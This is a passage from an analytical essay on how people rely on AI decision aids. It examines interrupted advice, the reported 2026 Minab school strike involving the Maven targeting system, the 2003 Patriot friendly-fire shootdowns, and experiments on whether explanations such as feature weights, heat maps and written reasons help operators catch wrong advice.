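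Trusting the program more does not protect staff when it is interrupted. Those who have followed it furthest from their usual practice are the most exposed, and they have little time to recover. Unlike Bainbridge's manual operators, who could come in before their shift, a nurse whose screen goes blank has to take over at once, in a situation that the ward's usual practice would not have produced.

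The tag-team games are a close test of this, because the strong player could lose control before any move. Their results suggest that designers can prepare a system for interruption by judging each step partly by the position it would leave for a weaker successor. The forgiving plan meets this standard, since staff who lose the program after the first step still get 0.6.

Sound advice can also fail because circumstances change, even when the aid is working. In the sepsis example, the pharmacy may have run out of the drug that was supposed to follow the smaller volume of fluid. If the program receives this information, it can compute a new plan. If it doesn't, a nurse has reason to ask whether to give more fluid only if they know the volume was small because the drug was supposed to follow.

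Professional Go players may face a mild version of this difficulty. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared 749,190 moves from before and after the release of a superhuman Go program. Players' moves improved most early in the game, when, the paper notes, uncertainty is highest. Another possible reason is that opening positions recur, so players can rehearse the program's replies, while later positions are mostly new and players have to choose their own moves.

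### What simpler advice costs

The forgiving plan is worth 0.8 when staff follow it perfectly, compared with 1 for the ambitious plan and 0.6 for habit, so it gives up half of the system's advantage over habit. Operators who could have carried out the ambitious plan lose that value, and they may not know the plan existed. Training, such as teaching chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, is meant to avoid this loss by preparing people to carry out the ambitious plan.

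Giving operators simpler advice can also make it seem necessary. If the system recommends only what they can already do, they get no practice at anything harder, and designers get no evidence that operators could manage it. A hospital could occasionally offer the ambitious plan where a failure would do little harm, to find out whether θ has risen.

Designing for the weakest operator isn't always safest. When Hamade and colleagues paired their programs with partners of a different strength, those built for the stronger version of Maia always worked with the weaker one, but those built for the weaker version didn't always work with the stronger one. The researchers suggest that programs built for the weaker version took more risks to exploit weak opponents, so the finding may not apply where there is no opponent.

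If operators differ greatly, a system could give them different advice. A hospital with an experienced day team and temporary staff at night might use the ambitious plan by day and the forgiving one by night. It would have to make sure the day team finished any ambitious plan before going home.

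## What part has the gap played in real military failures?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US intelligence records still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, chose its targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help plan strikes.

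Reports of the death toll differ. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, although the investigating general submitted a report in April. The causes of the strike had still not been stated by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays The Atlantic. Most public information about the decisions comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame. The fullest account is Bloomberg's September investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’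 that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials directly involved in the inquiry.

### An old label and a lost note

The school had once stood inside the military compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Military Times, citing Reuters, reports that the school also had its own website.

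In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops targets, according to Bloomberg's earlier report, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the record.

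At Minab, the analyst had private information that both Maven and the people approving targets lacked. Operators can use private information to correct a decision aid only if they have it themselves, and the analyst worked in another part of the system, years before the decision.

### How the site became a target

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. According to Bloomberg, the military entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day of the attack on Iran. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists. Before the attack, Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

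Accounts differ on how much of the targeting the AI did. Military Times describes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, as ranking targets within Maven by strategic importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. No published account shows that an AI system mistook a school for a base, and people had classified the site as a base years earlier.

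US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that the military had only days to assess and approve them. One team working around the clock for three days would have had about four minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 43 minutes per target, enough to look at a recent satellite image but not to commission a new one. In 2017, the US military began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and it took more than a year to update the critical information. Maven made it much faster to prepare a list of targets, but not to check whether each entry was still correct.

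But lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. Analysts had looked at the building several times in the years before the war, when they had no 24-hour target to meet, and had not corrected the wrong label.

It also passed human review. That process traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the site's classification reportedly stayed high throughout. Having many reviewers offers less protection than their number suggests if they all start from the same record, just as agreement between AI systems means less if they share the same errors.

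Two further checks might have brought in new evidence. The first was a review by Centcom's civilian-harm team, which was routine by then but not mandatory. The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. Bloomberg reported that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. The second was "target vetting", an optional process in which officials look at new imagery and at disagreements about what a site is. It is unclear whether Centcom did this, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

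### Staff who expected Maven to find old intelligence

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind potential targets. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir's spokesperson denied that the company had any duty to vouch for the data in Maven or to find flaws in the intelligence.

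People who wrongly believe that a program checks its data will take the absence of a warning as evidence that the data is correct. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong. A program that caught 90% of the wrong records would leave about two unflagged. Staff who believe the program does this, when it makes no such check, would underestimate the risk tenfold because all 20 errors are still there.

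This mistake is different from being unable to follow the system's reasoning. A planner at Centcom might have understood that Maven ranked the site so highly because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority and the site was recorded as belonging to it. An accurate explanation of the ranking would have repeated the error in the record. The planner needed to know that the classification was years old, that nobody had recently confirmed it, and that Maven had not compared it with new images or with the analyst's note.

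The mistake would also be an error of omission, like those in Skitka's cockpit experiments, where students missed events because their aid did not announce them. But the students' aid was meant to announce events, while some of Centcom's staff may have been relying on a check that did not exist.

### How well does the evidence support this reading?

Palantir's actions give it some support. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that the earlier version lacked these checks or did not perform them well enough.

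But Bloomberg's sources spoke only of "some" personnel and didn't say whether any of them handled the Minab target. Bloomberg's report therefore doesn't show that the misunderstanding caused the strike.

CNN's reporting points to a different cause. Three sources told the network that senior commanders had set aside warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was years out of date. These alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for someone to verify the information again (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of the sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). On this account, the commanders had been told that the records needed checking and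 took the risk anyway.

The warnings may still have been hard to use. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, so a large part of the list may have carried warnings. Suppose 600 of 1,000 records had one, including all 20 of the wrong records. A record with a warning would have a 3.3% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for the list as a whole, and staff would have had to verify 600 records to find the 20 errors. Analysts reportedly started with mobile and higher-threat sites, which left fixed sites such as Minab largely unverified. Commanders could therefore have known that the list contained errors without knowing which records were wrong. Even so, they could have kept unverified sites off the first day's list.

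Both accounts may be right, since commanders may have waived the warnings while lower-ranking staff assumed that Maven would catch anything serious. It is harder to explain why confidence in the site's classification reportedly stayed high at every stage despite the warnings, unless the reviewers did not see them or had grown used to ignoring them. The inquiry could settle this by establishing who saw the warnings and what each reviewer thought Maven had checked.

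Cohen reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike, and which might have provided other helpful evidence. A US official told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to replace that review.

There is stronger evidence that someone could have made the check. The building was visibly a school in commercial satellite images, and the school had a public website. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military target. An operator could therefore have closed the gap for this one site at Minab with a few minutes' work, but it was difficult to know which of 1,000 sites needed that work.

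### Would more AI have prevented the strike?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports interviews in which former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the strike on mistakes by human analysts. They said analysts failed to recognise changes in satellite imagery and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than the present system, and that even an internet search might have prevented the strike. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

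They are right that the error predated Maven's part in the campaign. Staff working from a paper list with the same classification could have chosen the same building. But these interviews took place before Bloomberg and CNN reported on what staff expected of Maven and what commanders did with the warnings. Even when human error creates a false record, reliance on software can make people less likely to notice it.

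Semafor's account also describes how AI could have helped. Human reviewers would normally check a target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they noticed an anomaly, they could request a computer-vision comparison of satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Running the comparison on every target would be a real improvement, because reviewers won't request one for errors they don't suspect.

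It is unknown how much a program that looks for changes would help. It would also flag new roofs, walls and car parks at sites that are still military, and someone would have to check these alerts. The person who described Maven's new functions said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for false alarms or missed errors.

Palantir denies that its software was responsible and says there is no evidence that it was at fault. The denial is compatible with what officials said about Centcom's staff, because software can meet its contract while its users rely on it for more than the contract requires. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. Palantir has an interest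 in denying fault, and outsiders cannot test its denial while the inquiry is secret.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries have published much more about two earlier accidents, in which US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries are ground-based air-defence units whose computers classify what their radar detects. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

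In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its board of inquiry, they had about one minute to decide. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. To the crew, this would have looked like confirmation. But the Patriot computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as hostile, so the check largely repeated evidence the computer had used.

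The crew could not easily get information from elsewhere. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only through another battery's radio. The board thought a better view of the wider situation would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

The crew also could not tell from the symbol how loosely the computer defined a missile. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than just the ones Iraq was likely to use, and the Tornado met those criteria as it descended to land. The board listed the crew's training as a contributing factor. The training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight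 path changed.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of Patriot. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A system that mistook one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The panel recommended involving operators more and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

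| | Tornado, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What operators saw | A symbol for an incoming missile | A Revolutionary Guard site among the recommended targets |
| Time to check | About one minute | Days, and years since the analyst's note |
| Evidence they could consult | An electronic query that the computer had already used | Recent satellite images and the school's website |
| What they may not have known | How broad the computer's criteria were | Whether anyone, or Maven, had checked the record |
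| Reason to trust the system | Training | Some staff expected it to flag old intelligence |

The information gap explains more of the Tornado accident than of the Minab strike. The Patriot crew believed that a missile would reach them within a minute, and they had no independent evidence against it. At Minab, public evidence contradicted the belief that the school was a naval facility, and commanders had reportedly seen warnings that their records were old. The soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* hesitated over an AI system's recommendations when a strike would harm many civilians, but they knew the stakes from the scenario. Reviewers who believed that the school was a naval facility had no such prompt to hesitate.

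### Maven's early use in Somalia and Syria

The US military introduced Maven's image-recognition programs in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased afterwards, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Shabibi found no evidence that the programs made strikes safer.

A before-and-after comparison like this cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The military has not disclosed how many strikes used Maven, so the later period may include many that did not. The US government also relaxed its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have led to more strikes and more harm per strike without AI. More strikes would mean more civilian deaths even if each strike was as dangerous as before. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes from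 the same months that did not, but this would require classified records. The analysis is more useful as a reply to the claim that AI had already made targeting more accurate, since those who make that claim have to supply the evidence.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, drawing on a book by Katrina Manson. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

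If his account is true, the program correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander could have confirmed this by looking at the same video. The detection did not show who was inside.

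## Do explanations help operators judge the advice?

Explanations tend to make operators more willing to accept an AI system's advice, but they only sometimes help operators tell right advice from wrong. Explanations help most when they make an answer much easier to check than to find. An explanation of advice drawn from hundreds of inputs rarely does this, although it can still help an operator correct a bad reading or help an applicant contest a decision.

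### How explanations are made and what they leave out

Researchers have mostly studied ranked feature weights, which measure how much each feature moved the prediction. One popular method, SHAP, adds the features to the calculation one at a time, in different orders, and averages the change each one makes. Suppose a sepsis program gives an average patient a risk of 10%. Low blood pressure or a high temperature alone would raise this to 20%, but both together would raise it to 81%. Whichever feature the method adds first contributes 10 points and the other contributes 61, so each gets an average weight of 35.5. The weights correctly add up to the 71-point increase, but a nurse who reads them can't tell that neither sign raises the risk much without the other.

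For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) made theirs by covering a small square of the image, recording how much the program's score for its answer changed, then moving the square and repeating. The map was brightest where covering the image changed the score most. The method ignored the direction of the change, so a bright area could have counted for the answer or against it. It also rescaled each map to the same range, so an area could look important even if covering it barely changed the score.

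A program can also show similar past cases. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed people two cases from a program's training data, with the program's prediction and the true answer for each. If the program got similar cases wrong, the user has a reason to doubt it. But when a program uses 200 variables, two patients can match on nearly all of them and differ on the one that matters.

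A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the advice, such as "no alert if blood pressure had been above 95". A program can find one by varying the inputs until its output changes. There are usually many possible counterfactuals, but the display includes only one or a few. Counterfactuals also describe the program rather than the patient, since a drug that raised the blood pressure might cancel the alert without curing the infection. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactuals got better ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction than two other kinds of explanation. The participants were not experts, and good ratings don't show that people made better decisions.

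Language models can write out reasons for their answers. These reasons are easy to read, but they are further output from the model and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. If an aid gives only the probability that its answer is right, the operator gets no reasons.

### The hospital alert with three features

Suppose the sepsis alert lists the three variables that added most to the patient's risk. Low blood pressure added 20 percentage points, a pulse of 118 added 14, and a high level of lactate, an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, added 12. Together they explain 46 of the 71 points between this patient's 81% risk and the average patient's 10%, and the other 197 variables explain the remaining 25.

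A nurse who knows that the cuff slipped can now see that the blood pressure reading mattered, measure it again and enter the correct value. A false reading large enough to cause an alert by itself will usually be near the top of the list, so the list helps the nurse spend two minutes on the right check. The list is less useful for an error with many small effects, such as a wrong body weight that slightly distorts a dozen drug doses.

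The list can also expose an irrelevant cue, such as the patient's bed number, which would make any nurse suspicious. Other cues are harder to judge. For example, staff may take blood at three in the morning only from patients they are worried about, so the time of a test can predict sepsis without adding anything to what staff already suspect.

A wrong weight is much harder to spot. A fast pulse is a familiar sign of infection, so an operator who sees it on the list will probably find it reasonable, whether the correct weight is 14 points or 4. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations in medicine, warns that a program's right and wrong predictions may be based on some of the same main features.

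Nor does the list settle whether the program has taken yesterday's surgery into account, since it shows only three of the 200 variables.

The list may also look normal for a kind of patient who was rare in the program's training data, such as someone taking drugs to protect a transplanted kidney. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) warn in their review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, that programs can perform worse on groups that differ from the patients in their training data. The nurse may know that this patient is unusual, but would also need to know which patients the training data included.

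If the program misses a case of sepsis, there is no alert to explain. Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, though they have not tested this claim.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of a correct answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as the task. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimate for every ingredient in a photo of a meal is about as hard as estimating the calories unaided.

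One experiment tested this with mazes that each had four possible exits. Participants had to choose the exit that the starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so those participants could check the answer by following the path instead of searching the whole maze.

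In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and also seems to have raised accuracy. In the second study, participants instead read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). They relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who had no explanation. The directions described the same path but took much more effort to follow across the maze.

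In a small exploratory study, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people reject answers they can see are wrong, but few real systems could mark their errors so clearly. A program that could detect when its path crossed a wall could look for another exit instead.

In a study of 114 people, over-reliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. If checking always turned a wrong answer into a right one, checking an AI that is right 80% of the time would earn an average of 10 extra cents per answer at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. If the AI were right 99% of the time, checking would earn only half a cent even at the higher rate. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate system, unless checking also becomes easier.

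A final study of 76 people measured how much money participants thought an explanation was worth. They valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and the explanations were easier to understand.

On this account, explanations should be able to help most where people can't do the task alone, as with the nurse's 9,600 readings. But a path that reaches a maze's exit without crossing a wall shows that the exit is right, however the AI found it, and the nurse's list doesn't prove the advice right in this way. A nurse who confirms all three readings on the list has checked the inputs behind 46 of the 71 points, but not the weights the program gave them or the other 197 variables.

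Advice drawn from a lot of data can still be easy to check if the conclusion depends on only a small part of the data. Suppose a program searches 10,000 pages of records and warns that a patient is allergic to a newly prescribed drug. If the program shows the page that records the allergy, the nurse can read it and check the warning. The nurse can't check the sepsis alert by reading a single page, because its estimate combines many small contributions.

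An experiment with 308 people supports this distinction. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictional language model. Explanations made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Participants were also less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject.

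An explanation that takes little effort to check may still not help if judging it requires knowledge the user lacks. Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. Showing feature weights increased over-reliance, while showing similar past cases reduced it and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the answer, when the explanation conflicted with what they knew about the features, or when they thought the AI would handle that kind of case badly. All three reasons depend on the user's own knowledge. The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which similar cases worked less well than feature weights.

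### Written reasons compared with probabilities

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of it, which was either written reasons or a heat map. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but not their average confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81, but accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

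In the second experiment, 100 students were split into five groups of 20. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Students given written reasons rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%). Students who instead saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did so in 30 of 80 cases (37.5%).

The difference is large, but a test across all four groups with AI gave p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold. Also, the written reasons came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came with answers from a program trained on these puzzles. The students' recovery rates could therefore differ because of the systems rather than the displays.

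Students who saw the probabilities also accepted fewer of the AI's right answers, 75.8% compared with 84.2% for students who read written reasons. Overall accuracy was 60.5% with probabilities and, by these figures, 57.0% with written reasons, a difference that was not significant. All the groups with AI did much better than students working alone, who were right 24.6% of the time, but even the best group was only about as accurate as the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time.

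The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested answers and was again right on six out of ten.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
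| Reasons written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Reasons written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the AI's reasons did best on every measure, and were the only group to do better than the AI alone. Even so, they failed to recover from more than half of its errors. (The paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so one set may be a copying error.)

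Written reasons may have worked better here because they took less effort to check. A student can compare a written argument with the question sentence by sentence, but has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture, much like following written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that explanations work better when they take the same form as the task. However, the experiments differed in their AI systems and the quality of their explanations, as well as in the task. The groups were small, and the researchers did not calculate in advance how many students they needed.

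### What a probability can and can't show

The probabilities were also less useful in the LSAT experiment, because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A probability helps an operator only if it is reasonably well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 81% of alerts given an 81% probability are right.

Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration for a particular group. Suppose a program issues 200 alerts, each giving an 81% chance of sepsis, for 180 ordinary patients and 20 transplant patients. If 153 of the ordinary patients (85%) and nine of the transplant patients (45%) have sepsis, then 162 of the 200 alerts (81%) are right. A nurse who trusts the 81% will be far too confident about the transplant patients, and the hospital will find the problem only if it checks that group separately.

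A probability is quick to read, and an alert at 55% gives the nurse more reason to look for an error than one at 95%. The probability does not help the nurse decide what to check, but the list of features suggests where to look, so the two displays could work well together.

People may also make poor use of good probabilities. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule on the answers already collected in the second puzzle experiment. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have raised accuracy from the students' 60.5% to 69.5%, but it still needs a test with new participants.

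### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of explanations with professionals. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. About half the clinicians saw only an AI model's predictions, and the rest also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. The model was deliberately biased in three of the six cases with AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

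Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The Hospitalist reports that a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The explanations therefore did little to reduce the harm biased models did to clinicians' accuracy.

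One biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps meant to explain its predictions highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. An explanation ought to expose such signs, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice them.

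The clinicians may not have understood what the heat map meant. A bright area over a bone shows which part of the image affected the prediction, but clinicians still had to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age. A line such as "Age over 80: +40 points" might have been easier to question. The experiment is good evidence against relying on heat maps to expose bias, but weaker evidence against explanations in general. It was also an online survey rather than a test of clinicians at work.

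### More accurate, but no better at spotting errors?

Several other experiments have found that doctors are more accurate with explanations. In the 2024 paper *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions had a balanced accuracy of 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% with AI predictions alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on images with lesions and on images without them. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

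The gains are often smaller or less certain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement.

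An explanation can raise doctors' accuracy without making them better at spotting a system's errors. Suppose a system is right in 90% of yes/no cases, and doctors override 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 78%. If an explanation is persuasive enough to halve both rates, their accuracy rises to 84%, but they are still three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. With a system that is right half the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 70% to 60%.

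Explanations seem to persuade doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews the clinical research and concludes that nearly all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but don't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Persuasion could therefore produce good results in trials of accurate systems and bad results with biased ones.

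In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, or a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

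Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures provide little support for this. Radiologists who saw these reasons followed 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Those who saw little or no explanation followed 25.0% when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6% when it was not. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did much worse, following the first one at least 63% of the time when it was wrong.

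GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. One more correct diagnosis out of 20 could raise a group's accuracy by up to five points, which might account for much of the 7.2-point difference. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right. But when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 did equally well in every format, they found no significant effect. They point out that this excludes cases where GPT-4's help made a larger difference. Step-by-step reasons may well improve diagnosis, but the experiment does not show that they help radiologists catch errors.

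Less experienced people may benefit most from good explanations but also be most easily misled by bad ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts gained no significant benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

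### Where explanations are worth having

On a hospital ward, the best reason to show explanations may be that they help staff correct false readings. The experiments with doctors mostly measured whether the doctors reached the right diagnosis from prepared cases, so they provide little evidence about this benefit. A better test would add false readings to some cases, show the main features behind the advice to half of the nurses, and count how many false readings each group corrected.

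Explanations also help people contest decisions. If a bank tells a loan applicant that three missed payments lowered their score, the applicant can show that they made the payments. This helps the applicant even if the explanation doesn't make the bank's employee any better at judging scores. But the explanation has to describe what actually lowered the score, since a plausible but false reason written by a language model could lead the applicant to dispute the wrong record.

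There is good evidence that explanations can reduce unjustified rejection. In the LSAT experiment, the AI's written reasons raised acceptance of right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. The extra detail in *Black Box Warfare* also made soldiers less averse to an AI's recommendations, though it is unclear whether those recommendations were sound. Doctors still rejected some correct advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but when their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's answer only 64.3% of the time.

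A hospital that uses explanations to encourage staff to accept an AI system's advice should first make sure the system is accurate for the hospital's own patients. It should then measure how often staff accept wrong advice.

Some errors that are hard for a nurse to see in one explanation become clear across thousands. The CLIX-M checklist recommends looking at which features matter most across all of a program's predictions, since an unexpectedly large weight on age or race can indicate bias. A hospital that did this could find that a model was diagnosing pneumonia from old age, without relying on a clinician to notice the problem on a single X-ray.

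## What should the operator be shown, and when?

An operator with two minutes can't read 200 variables, so the designers of a decision aid have to choose what to leave out. They can select a few facts for each case, leave out the recommendation, show it only in some cases, or make the operator answer before seeing it. Selecting facts case by case works well in theory, but the main evidence for it is a simulation without human participants. Researchers have tested the other designs on people, mostly non-experts. Some of these designs reduced over-reliance, but they usually also slowed people down or led them to ignore some correct advice.

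### Choosing facts for a reader

Guo and Spiess model a program that has access to every feature of a case and shows a person at most k of them, without a recommendation. The person knows how common each feature is, estimates the ones not shown, and decides. They assume that the designer and the person want the same result.

This design lets operators check the facts against the record and combine them with information only they have. A language model's summary may contain false statements, whereas the selected facts match the record. But the display will repeat errors in the record, such as a false reading from a slipped blood-pressure cuff.

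The best selection depends on how the person reads it. A naive reader takes the facts at face value and ignores why the program chose them. A sophisticated reader also draws conclusions from the choice. If X stands for all the features and S for the set the program chose, their beliefs are

naive: P(X | values in S)

sophisticated: P(X | values in S, and the program chose S)

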